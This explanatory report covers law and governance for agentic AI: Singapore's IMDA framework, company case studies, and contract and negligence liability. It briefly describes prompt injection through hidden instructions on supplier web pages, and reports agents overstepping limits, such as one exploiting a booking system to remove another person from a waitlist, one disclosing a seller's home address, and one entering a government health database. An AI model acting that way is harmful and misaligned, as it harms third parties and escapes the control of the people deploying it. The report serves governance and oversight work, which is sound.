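# Binding Law or Voluntary Guidance for Agentic AI

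## What is an AI agent, and what makes a rule about it binding?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal a person has set. Agentic AI means systems made of one or more such agents. Businesses already use them to write software, answer customers, process refunds and order supplies. The best-known official document about them is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It is a set of recommendations, so it is not illegal for a company to ignore it. Policymakers elsewhere have to decide whether to copy that approach or pass rules that a court can enforce.

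### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot answers a question with text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is built from the same parts, which IMDA lists as a language model, written instructions that set its role, and often a memory of earlier exchanges. In an agent, the model also plans a series of steps for a task and can call tools, which are functions for searching the web, writing to a database or making a payment. The agent may also use protocols, which are standard ways of connecting to tools and other agents. IMDA counts the restraints on an agent as parts of it too: access controls, automatic checks on its behaviour, points where a human must approve, and logs.

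These parts become an agent when they run in a loop. The model picks a step, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to pick the next step. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of how eleven official and academic texts define agentic AI, locates the real difference in the move from a single pass through the model to a repeated cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. Web access alone does not make a chatbot an agent. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), the joint body of four UK regulators, notes that many chatbots look things up. An agent also uses what it finds to choose its next action and carry it out.

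Suppose an office manager tells a purchasing agent to replace the broken chairs for no more than $2,000. The agent reads the inventory to see how many chairs are broken, searches suppliers' websites, finds that the cheapest chair is out of stock, switches to another supplier, places the order, pays with the company's card and files the invoice. The manager set the goal, but the steps, including the switch to another supplier, came from the model.

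A mistake at one step can affect later steps. If the agent misreads the inventory at the first step, the company pays for the wrong number of chairs at the fifth. The websites are also a risk, because a dishonest supplier could hide an instruction on a page for any visiting agent to order from that supplier at full price. Engineers use the term "prompt injection" for text planted in material an agent reads, which the agent then treats as an instruction.

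Something close to this happened in 2025, when the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office, choosing stock, finding suppliers and setting prices. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts the results. Claude found suppliers for the drinks employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked for them. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The sums were small, and these were 2025 models. The case matters for law because the loss built up over many small transactions rather than coming from a single wrong answer, and somebody could have stopped each transaction.

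### Action-space and autonomy

How much damage an agent can do depends on its action-space and its autonomy, which are easy to confuse. The action-space is the range of things the agent is able and permitted to do, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and how often a human steps in.

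The purchasing agent's action-space is small if it can only read supplier websites, larger if it can write to the company's order system, and larger still if it holds a payment card. IMDA singles out agents that operate an ordinary computer and browser, since these can do nearly anything a person at a keyboard can. The purchasing agent's autonomy is low if it must follow a fixed procedure and high if it is told to use its own judgement.

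An agent can have high autonomy and a small action-space, or the reverse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background, unsupervised. Another agent might have many powerful tools but check with its user before each use. The paper uses "agency" for roughly what IMDA calls action-space. Its main claim is that autonomy is a design choice. A very capable model can still be required to ask before acting, so more capable models need not be less supervised. Lawmakers can therefore regulate the two separately. A rule could deny the agent a payment card, or it could allow the card and require a person to approve each payment.

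IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, citing Feng and colleagues. Applied to the chairs, they look like this:

- **Agent proposes, human operates.** The manager reviews and approves every action.
- **Agent and human collaborate.** The manager approves the significant steps, such as any payment, and can pause the agent or take over its work at any time.
- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent stops only at critical steps or failures, for example a payment above a set amount. If that amount is $5,000, the chairs go through without anyone looking.
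- **Agent operates, human observes.** Nobody approves anything while the agent works. Someone may audit the orders afterwards.

Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA's list has all of these except the consultant, who gives feedback on the agent's plan and can pause it, but may be unable to take over the work. The UK regulators use a different five-step scale, which the law firm Ashurst summarises as running from "tool" through "assistant" and "operator" to "collaborator" and "autonomous actor", with the last two largely theoretical. "Operator" refers to the human at the bottom step of Feng and colleagues' scale, but to the agent at the middle step of the UK regulators' scale. Because the scales differ, a statute that attached duties to "level 3 agents" would have to define its own.

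Osmond and Jego object to any scale of autonomy because, in their view, a system either runs in a loop with tools or it does not. That seems right about the loop, but the broader objection seems too strong, since the number of turns a person must approve can vary once the loop is running. Their more useful complaint is that official definitions focus on "reasoning" and "autonomy" and neglect what engineers set, such as the system's standing instructions, its permissions and the restrictions on its environment. The concept of action-space covers much of this.

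### No agreed definition

IMDA concedes that there is no consensus on what defines an AI agent, and the companies that build agents do not agree either. Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two companies' definitions in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. A program that fills in expense claims by following a fixed script might meet OpenAI's definition but would probably not meet Anthropic's.

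Official bodies also differ on scope. IMDA counts a system with a single agent as agentic. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an article on the AI policy site of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, reserves the term for several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and work on it for extended periods. The lone purchasing agent would count as agentic AI in Singapore but not under the OECD article's definition. The UK regulators include agents built on any kind of algorithm, even recommender systems, whereas IMDA concentrates on agents built on generative models.

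Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of an AI agent in any major treaty, statute or regulation. Existing laws mostly cover agents under broader terms such as "AI system". A loose definition does little harm in a recommendation, because a reader can judge whether the advice fits, but the definition in a statute determines who has to obey it.

### The ladder of rules

Governments can put the same sentence, say "a person must approve any payment above $5,000", into documents with very different legal force. The table lists the usual types of document, though details vary between countries.

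| Form | Who issues it | Whom it addresses | What follows a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | The legislature | Anyone the text covers, such as the firms that build or use agents | Fines, court orders or compensation; sometimes criminal penalties |
| Regulation made under a statute | A minister or regulator, using a power the statute grants | People and firms within the reach of that power | Usually the penalties the statute provides |
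| Statutory code | A regulator or minister whom a statute authorises to write one | Firms that already have duties under the statute | No penalty for departing from the code itself, but courts or regulators must take it into account when they judge whether a firm broke the statute |
| Government policy document | A ministry or the government as a whole | Mainly the government's own departments and regulators | Nothing for a private firm |
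| Technical standard | A standards body, usually with industry experts on its committees | Any organisation that chooses to adopt it | Loss of a certificate or a claim under a contract; more if a statute refers to the standard |
| Voluntary guidance (soft law) | A ministry or regulator | Organisations the issuer hopes to influence | No penalty of its own |

Binding law, meaning a rule that a court or regulator can enforce against those it addresses, covers the top two rows. The statutory code falls between binding law and voluntary guidance, since a firm may depart from it but should have a reason. The UK may soon have such a code for agents. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, reports that the UK's data protection regulator opened a six-week call for evidence in October 2026 to shape guidance and a statutory code.

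A document's name is a poor guide to its place on the ladder. An EU "regulation" is a law in its own right that binds directly in every member state, so the EU AI Act, which is a regulation, belongs in the top row. The EU also has a "code of practice" for the most general AI models. Joining it is voluntary, but according to Gardhouse and colleagues, a company that complies with it is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. An official paper may not even be policy. The UK regulators state on the second page of their March 2026 paper that nobody should take it as an indication of current or future policy.

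Guidance is the form most likely to mislead, because some of it describes binding law. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a short web page for businesses. The page recommends testing agents, monitoring them and fixing problems quickly. Ignoring the page carries no penalty, but breaking the consumer law behind it can lead to fines of up to 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover. Singapore's framework is also voluntary, but organisations there remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as the legal publisher Conventus Law notes in its summary. Following official guidance therefore doesn't guarantee that a firm complies with the law, and ignoring it isn't necessarily illegal.

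### Before the harm and after it

Binding rules also differ in when they apply. An advance duty is an obligation to take precautions before any harm occurs. A law might require the company to test its purchasing agent, log every order and have a person approve large payments. If the company skips the tests, a regulator can fine it even if every order arrived and nobody lost money. The EU AI Act largely works this way for uses it classes as high-risk, where providers must show that a system conforms to the rules before they sell it.

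Liability is legal responsibility to compensate for harm after it occurs. If the agent, while searching for chairs, floods a small supplier's website with requests and knocks it offline for a day, the supplier could sue. In many legal systems, the court would ask whether the company met the standard of care, the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable firm. No official needs to have inspected anything beforehand, and no one is liable if no harm occurs.

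The test of which kind of rule applies is whether the firm can be in breach before anything has gone wrong. A fine doesn't settle this, since regulators also fine firms for harm already done. The two kinds also interact. A judge deciding what a reasonable firm would have done may look at what official guidance recommended at the time, which is one way a voluntary document can gain legal weight.

### Developer, deployer and user

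A rule also has to apply to someone. The developer is whoever builds the underlying model or the agent. In the chair example, there are probably two developers, an AI laboratory that trained the model and a software firm that turned it into a purchasing product. EU law calls the party that puts a model or system on the market the "provider". The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own operations or services, here the company that needs chairs. The user is the person who gives the agent its task, here the office manager. For a shop's customer service agent, the user would be a customer outside the organisation.

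Real supply chains are longer. IMDA's diagram also includes platform providers and tool suppliers, and IMDA notes that one organisation can fill several roles. The boundaries between roles can also shift. Osmond and Jego describe a company that takes a freely downloadable model, wraps it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The company looks like a deployer, but it has built the part that makes the system an agent. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, model providers usually have more expertise and money, while firms further down the chain better understand where and how the agent will run.

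The CMA tells businesses that, under UK consumer law, they are responsible to customers for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even when another firm designed or supplied it. The contract between the business and its supplier determines how they share the cost.

### The question

Some existing law already applies to agents in every country, whether or not the country passes a law specifically about them. The four UK regulators agree that agents fall within existing regimes, and in October 2026 they followed up with DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. In the United States, Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* makes the same point about liability under consumer protection law.

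Consumer law of this kind is enforceable and covers agents, but its drafters did not have them in mind. Singapore's framework was written specifically for agents but is not enforceable. The EU AI Act is enforceable and treats most agents as AI systems, though legislators wrote it before agents came into wide use. General law already applies to agents, so the question is whether a country also needs enforceable rules written for them. The answer may differ by party and by kind of duty. For instance, a country could place advance duties on deployers whose agents can move money and hold everyone else only to ordinary liability rules.

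## What does Singapore's 2026 framework ask of companies that use agents?

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, launched the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry aimed it at organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The laboratories that train the underlying models appear mostly as suppliers with whom a deployer has to sign a contract.

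IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June, after more than 60 companies had commented on the first version. The four parts stayed the same: assess and bound the risks, make humans accountable, apply technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly. The new material covers risks when several agents interact, ways to check whether human approvers are still paying attention, the choice between limits built into a system and limits written in a prompt, and the review of changes to an agent already in use. IMDA also added fifteen case studies, including one of its own. It phrases most of its advice as what organisations "should" do or "should consider", and lets them set nearly all the thresholds.

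### Assess and bound the risks

The framework says a company should first ask whether the job suits an agent, since an ordinary program that follows fixed steps may do it better. If an agent still seems worthwhile, the company should estimate how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.

The harm an agent can cause depends on how much error its task can tolerate, what it can access, and whether its actions can be undone. An agent with access to sensitive data can leak it. An agent can damage a database if it has permission to write to it, but not if it can only read it. An agent can move a meeting it scheduled for the wrong day, but it can't take back an email to a customer.

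Mistakes become more likely as the agent gets more autonomy, a more complex task or more exposure to material from outside the company. Version 1.5 added two factors: the complexity of the whole system, and reliance on an agent that somebody else provides or operates, because the company may see little of how that agent works.

The purchasing agent from the previous section would rate as fairly risky, even though buying chairs is routine, because it reads web pages written by strangers, holds a payment card and makes purchases that may be hard to cancel. IMDA gives no formula for combining the factors, so two companies could reasonably rate the same agent differently.

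Next, the company sets limits on its agents. IMDA recommends "least privilege", meaning that an agent gets only the tools and data its task requires. It also recommends fixed procedures for routine work, a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline, and a sealed-off environment for risky jobs such as running code. The drug company MSD, for example, by default confines agents bundled with a vendor's software to that vendor's product. Some risk will remain, and the company decides for itself whether that risk is tolerable.

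Each agent should also have its own identity, which it can prove cryptographically, and a person, department or supervising agent should answer for it. A central system should issue and track these identities, so that the company knows which agents it has and can remove the ones it no longer needs. As a rule of thumb, employees shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, so an office manager who can't open the payroll files can't let an agent open them. IMDA admits that today's login systems handle this poorly. Most are built for a single individual with fixed permissions, while an agent may serve several people with different rights, or start other agents to do parts of its job.

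### How Dayos sorted its agent's work

In the clearest worked example, Dayos, a business software company headquartered in Singapore, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Before the launch, it scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The company used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

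| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Propose a fix and carry it out once the user confirms. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2. Moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and write up a fix. An engineer must approve it before anything runs |
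| 3. High severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Software releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

The agent would settle about 600 of every 1,000 tickets without an engineer, prepare 300 for an engineer's approval and leave 100 alone. Dayos says it will reconsider some of the third tier as safeguards improve.

Access requests seem an odd fit for the first tier because, although Dayos can withdraw access quickly, it can't undo whatever someone has already read. The company reports that the switch took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case illustrates how a firm can sort tasks by risk, but it is poor evidence of how well the sorting has worked because Dayos reports no error rate.

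### Make humans accountable

IMDA says that the organisation that deploys an agent and the people who oversee it remain accountable for what the agent does. Executives should decide what agents may be used for, product teams should test and monitor them, security staff should look for weaknesses, and users should attend training and report faults. Contracts with suppliers should specify who handles security, performance and data protection. The company should also ask suppliers for technical features such as logs of the agent's actions. If a supplier can't offer them, IMDA suggests finding another supplier, building the agent in-house or keeping it away from sensitive data.

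The second part also covers approval checkpoints. IMDA suggests that a person approve high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and atypical behaviour. Examples of irreversible actions include permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments, while an example of atypical behaviour is a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users might add checkpoints of their own.

The payment example is hard to reconcile with IMDA's levels of human involvement, one of which lets an agent pay without approval up to a preset amount, so a company could cite the document to support either practice. Terminal 3, a data privacy firm in Hong Kong, uses a workable compromise for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises the agent to use certain employee records and caps the total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits.

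Approval only helps if the approver is paying attention. People who have approved hundreds of correct requests tend to trust the next one, a habit known as automation bias. IMDA therefore recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and perhaps a written justification for high-risk decisions. Version 1.5 suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take. A reviewer who approves every request within two seconds probably isn't checking them. But a low rejection rate could also mean that the agent is good, so a company can use these figures only to decide what to investigate.

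Companies can also protect users' attention by asking for approval less often. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without permission but needs permission to edit them, which expires when the session ends. Users can permanently approve a type of command, but CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command of that type looks suspicious.

### Apply technical controls

Suppose the purchasing agent has a budget of $2,000. The company can write the limit into the agent's instructions, or it can give the agent a card that declines any payment above $2,000. The card limit holds whatever the model does, but the written limit works only if the model follows it every time, and a prompt injection on a supplier's page might cause the model to ignore it.

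IMDA prefers limits of the second kind, especially for riskier actions. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the company should block the tool. If the agent must follow a set procedure, the company should build the sequence into the software. IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to capture in a fixed rule, such as harmful content, where a second model may be better at spotting problems. This preference for the second kind is probably the framework's most useful technical recommendation and one of the easiest for an outsider to check, for example by confirming that a card has a spending limit.

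Before release, the company should test whether the agent picks the right tools, stays within its permissions, asks for approval when it should and handles errors. Because an agent can behave differently on the same input, IMDA recommends repeating the tests and examining each step as well as the final result.

A trial by Google and three Singapore government agencies illustrates why the steps matter. The agencies tested agents that operate an ordinary computer, and one task was to help citizens apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application didn't need. Judging from its logged reasoning, it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes acted as if it had to use all the information it had. A test that checked only whether the form was complete would have missed this. In another test, a malicious chatbot told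 the agent to visit arbitrary web addresses, and the agent sometimes did.

Testing can't cover everything, so IMDA recommends releasing agents in stages, starting with trained users, trusted tools or low-risk systems. GovTech, the government's technology agency, applied all three limits when it introduced two coding agents in October 2025. Only its own employees could use them, they couldn't connect to external tool servers, and they worked only on less critical systems. GovTech is now extending access to developers in other agencies, and contractors will follow.

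Once an agent is running, the company should log its actions, set alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access, and decide in advance which alerts stop the agent until a person has reviewed them. Nobody should be able to delete the logs of a failure. IMDA also wants a fresh review when something important changes, such as the underlying model, because a small change to one agent can disrupt others that depend on it.

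### Enable users

The fourth part distinguishes people who deal with an organisation's agent, such as customers, from employees who use one in their work. Companies should tell customers at the point of contact that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, how it uses their data and which human to contact if it goes wrong. Workday, which makes human resources software, gives users a factsheet for this purpose. According to the factsheet, Workday's recruiting agent can compare candidates with the job requirements but can't make hiring decisions.

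Employees need the same information plus training in how agents typically fail. They also need to keep their skills. Agents tend to take over the entry-level tasks from which new staff learn the job, so a company may later have nobody who can do the work by hand when an agent breaks down.

IMDA applied all four parts of its framework to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through chat apps such as Telegram and that launched with few security controls. It advises companies to keep OpenClaw away from critical systems, sensitive data and financial transactions, and off employees' main work devices. It also recommends running several narrow agents instead of one with unrestricted access, giving each its own credentials, testing the restrictions by attempting forbidden actions, and not leaving OpenClaw unsupervised for long. Following all of this advice would greatly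 limit OpenClaw's ability to do many things unattended, which is mostly why people want it.

### What happens if a company ignores it?

The framework is voluntary, so a company faces no penalty under it for giving an agent full write access to its customer database with no checkpoints or logs. The framework also gives customers no right to know that they are talking to an agent.

Companies that use agents must still follow other laws. In a reply to the MP Alex Yeo on 7 July, MDDI (2026) said that employers who use AI tools will have to comply with the forthcoming Workplace Fairness Act, which requires fair and merit-based employment practices. If a hiring agent rejected applicants unfairly, the employer could not defend itself by saying that guidance on agents is voluntary. The ministry also cited the Online Criminal Harms Act, which the police can use to disrupt scams that rely on AI. The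 next section covers contract and negligence law, which also matter.

Companies may also face guidelines from sector regulators. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, has consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk. MDDI wrote that such sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for future policy. A guideline could therefore become a binding rule later, though the ministry did not say that any particular one would.

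### Does anyone follow it?

There doesn't seem to be a public figure for how many companies follow the framework. MDDI (2026) told Parliament in February that IMDA has published data on AI adoption in a yearly report on the digital economy since 2023. Those data don't show how many companies follow the framework, because a company can use AI without following it.

The remaining evidence is the feedback from more than 60 companies and the fourteen case studies from outside IMDA. Both show that large firms, including Google, Tencent and the bank OCBC, took the framework seriously enough to contribute, but they are much weaker evidence that it changed what anyone did. The contributors volunteered descriptions of their own practices, and several sell the products they describe. GovTech's staged release began three months before the framework existed. IMDA seems to have collected good practice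 from careful organisations, as it set out to do. The case studies don't show how careless companies behave, and those are the companies a binding law would mainly be for.

### What has the government said about legislation?

Through much of 2026, MPs asked when the guidance might become compulsory. In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger a move from a voluntary code to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) named no trigger in its reply, but said that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and that it would keep monitoring how sectors use agents and adjust the framework as necessary.

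MDDI gave a fuller answer in July, when Yeo quoted the government's commitment in its AI strategy to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective" and asked what would count as necessary. The ministry said the need for regulation depends on how people deploy a technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively. Where existing measures fall short and "a suitable response can be designed", the government will act. The ministry's example was a law against digitally manipulated content depicting election candidates, which shows that Singapore will legislate on a specific AI harm. Yeo also asked whether the ministry would require human oversight of fully automated decisions, but it did not commit to doing so.

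In August, Cai Yinzhou asked what standard of care applies to companies that deploy autonomous agents and whether requirements for high-consequence uses would become mandatory. MDDI (2026) repeated the framework's advice and referred Cai to the July answer, but did not specify a legal standard of care.

Teo went further on 17 September, in a LinkedIn post comparing AI with civil aviation. She wrote that passengers expect to land safely because of "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations", and added, "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI." AsiaOne reported the post as *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026), a headline stronger than her words. Aviation safety rests on binding rules, so the comparison suggests she expects some for AI eventually. But she also said the safeguards need more time for research and testing. She announced no bill and gave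 no date, and the initiatives she listed were testing tools, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the existing voluntary frameworks.

AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026) reported that at least three MPs filed questions about an experimental OpenAI agent that had got into an Australian government health database. Teo replied in writing on 6 October that no Singapore agency had reported a cyberattack by an unsupervised agent, and called for a "risk-based and multi-layered approach". The next day Tan Kiat How, a Senior Minister of State in the same ministry, told Parliament that existing guidelines and regulations already apply to agents. Elysia Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We are reviewing how to adapt and strengthen these frameworks and systems."

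CNA's headline on Teo's answer, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026), does not necessarily mean that a law is coming. A safeguard can be a technical control, a new recommendation or a tougher licence condition, and the government was still studying the options. Tan Kiat How's review might lead to legislation, but he did not say that it would. The only firm plan in finance also concerns guidance. Elysia Tan reports that MAS intends to consult in 2027 on what further guidance on agents firms would find useful.

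### The testing kit and the November measures

On 14 October, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced a starter kit for testing agents (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). The kit helps companies check which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, what decisions it made along the way, and whether it stayed within its permissions. More than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Microsoft and Singtel, helped develop it.

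Ng cited several recent incidents besides the Australian breach. One agent, told to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. Meta's consumer agent, Muse, gave out a seller's home address and arranged for a buyer to go there without the seller's knowledge. The kit is directly relevant to such cases, because an agent may get the result its user wanted in a way nobody would have approved.

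IMDA also named the first five companies accredited to test AI systems for others. Two of them, PwC Singapore and Knovel Engineering, had contributed case studies to the framework. Singapore is building a testing industry before deciding whether to make testing compulsory, and having that industry in place would make a mandate easier to carry out. Chee reports no obligation to use either the kit or the testers.

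On 4 November Parliament debated a proposal from the MP Tin Pei Ling for a national registry where anyone could verify an agent's identity and authority. Jasmin Lau, another Senior Minister of State, supported the aim but did not commit to the registry. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), she said the government would build on emerging standards and assess whether one "may eventually be needed". Meanwhile, MAS is developing a system with banks and AI firms to check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's domain name system could identify agents. GovTech is building an internal register of government agents and the officers responsible for them. These projects act on the framework's advice on identity, which a single company can't fully follow until other organisations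 can recognise its agents.

Two days later, IMDA, GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2026) issued a joint advisory for consumers. It followed the arrival of Muse in Singapore, and AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026) also lists OpenAI's Dots and OpenClaw among the products concerned. The framework addresses organisations, so people who run an agent for themselves had little official advice before the advisory.

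Much of the advice carries over from the framework. Lee (2026), in *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*, reports that the agencies advise users to connect only the apps they need, avoid linking banking, government or healthcare accounts, and approve important actions one at a time instead of choosing "always allow". They also advise users to set permissions in the apps themselves rather than rely solely on instructions typed into the chat, which an agent may not follow consistently.

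In the advisory, the agencies tell users, "You remain responsible for how you use AI agents," including for what the agents do on their behalf. They add that users may also be liable, depending on the circumstances and applicable laws. An advisory can't create that liability, so how much a user or company would owe depends on the general law.

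## How far does existing general law cover what an agent does?

An AI agent can't own money, pay damages or go to prison, so a court that hears a dispute about one has to find a person or company behind it. Contract law determines whether the agent's deals bind anyone, and negligence and product liability law determine who pays for damage. Regulators or prosecutors can also take action under data protection, consumer and computer misuse law. Most decided cases concern chatbots or simpler trading programs, and a ruling in one country doesn't bind courts in another, so applying these rulings to agents involves some guesswork.

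### Blaming the agent

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, to buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. Before a tribunal in British Columbia, it argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay 812 Canadian dollars. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recounts the case in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), its analysis of a bill on the same subject.

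A German court reached a similar result in June 2026. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, treating them as an expression of Google's own business, and rejected the defence that users know to check what an AI tells them.

California's Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from asserting as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

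This law changes less than it seems to. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with that defence, and it stressed that victims would still have to prove every element of their case. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as barring all evidence about the AI, but the enacted text lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A company in California therefore can't defend itself by blaming the agent, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, which will sometimes be just as effective.

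### Contracts an agent makes

Suppose the purchasing agent orders 80 chairs when the office needs 8. Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, dealt with a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), before anyone was using language models to buy things.

B2C2 used software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2's programmer had written a fallback rule for the software to offer ether, a cryptocurrency, at about 10 bitcoin each if the exchange had almost no other orders. That price was roughly 250 times the market rate. On 19 April 2017, after Quoine had failed to make necessary changes to several of its critical systems, Quoine's software forced two customers out of their positions and bought ether for them at the fallback price. Quoine then cancelled the trades. B2C2 sued because the exchange's terms made filled orders irreversible.

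B2C2 won on this point. The majority held that a contract forms when one program accepts another's offer, even if no human on either side knows about it beforehand. Quoine argued that a mistake had undermined the trades, a defence that depends partly on what the other side knew. No human at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened, so the judges considered what its programmer knew from the time the code was written until the trades took place. The programmer had chosen the price to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, not to exploit other people's errors.

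The majority also thought the customers' mistake couldn't undo the contracts, because they had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. At common law, a mistake about a contract's terms, such as the price, can undo it, but a mistaken assumption about the surrounding circumstances can't. A company with 80 chairs would probably have to keep them for the same reason, since the order stated the number and price correctly and the error was in the inventory. If a supplier had hidden an instruction on its website to cause the order, the company would have a much better case, because the supplier would have set out to exploit the error.

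It is unclear how far the ruling extends to today's agents. Both programs in the case were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the judges could work backwards from a trade to what the programmer intended. An agent built on a language model may contain no rule about price. A laboratory trained the model, a software firm gave it tools, the office manager asked for chairs, and perhaps none of them considered what would happen if the inventory was wrong. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for AI with "a mind of its own", and the appeal judges left that question undecided.

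Jonathan Mance, who dissented, proposed a test that might suit such agents better because it doesn't depend on what a programmer was thinking years earlier. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have let Quoine undo them because any trader would have recognised a breakdown at once. A later court might favour this test, but the majority's approach is the law in Singapore for now.

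Statutes on electronic transactions support the majority's starting point. The US E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each action, and prevents courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because such a program made it. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that this rule applies only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Singapore's Electronic Transactions Act has a comparable rule for automated message systems.

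Attribution will often depend on authority. Actual authority is permission the company gave. Apparent authority arises when the company's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe it gave permission. If the office manager caps the budget at $2,000 in the agent's instructions but lets the agent use a company account and a card with no limit, a supplier who receives a $9,000 order can see the account and the card but not the instructions. A court could well make the company pay. A card that declines large payments would prevent the dispute, which gives companies a legal reason to follow IMDA's advice on building limits into systems. But judges developed these rules for human representatives, and few have yet applied them to AI agents.

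### Careless use

Negligence law matters most to people who have no contract with the company. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement in July 2026 on how English private law applies to AI. The statement isn't binding, but English judges have adopted the panel's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

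The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* explains that much depends on what the AI can do and how closely someone supervised it, or should have. Victims who were careless themselves share the responsibility, so a business that ignored a supplier's warnings, or watched an agent make errors without stepping in, might receive lower damages.

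Courts use "unforeseeable" more narrowly than people do in conversation, because judges ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole and a boy was burned when one exploded. His claim succeeded because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite the case to argue that an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. They are promoting their own system for registering agents, but they seem to be right on this point. Few people would have predicted that Anthropic's vending agent would order live fish, but the risk that it would waste money on unsuitable stock was easy to predict.

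A more serious limit is that English law treats an AI agent differently from an employee. Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay if an employee carelessly injures someone at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule doesn't extend to an AI's own acts, because AI has no legal personality in English law, as Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains. The victim has to show that a person or company was careless, for example in choosing the agent, giving it access or supervising it. If everybody took reasonable care and the agent still did damage, the victim may get nothing.

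There are exceptions. A hospital trust can't escape its duty to patients by blaming the firm that built a faulty diagnostic tool, though the law firm Mills & Reeve notes that the trust can seek a contribution from the developer. American courts may also be more willing to reason by analogy. Baker McKenzie thinks American vicarious liability rules support holding the company behind an agent responsible.

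English courts also rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility towards the claimant. If the purchasing agent floods the small supplier's website with requests, the supplier might therefore struggle to recover a day's lost sales.

### Defective products

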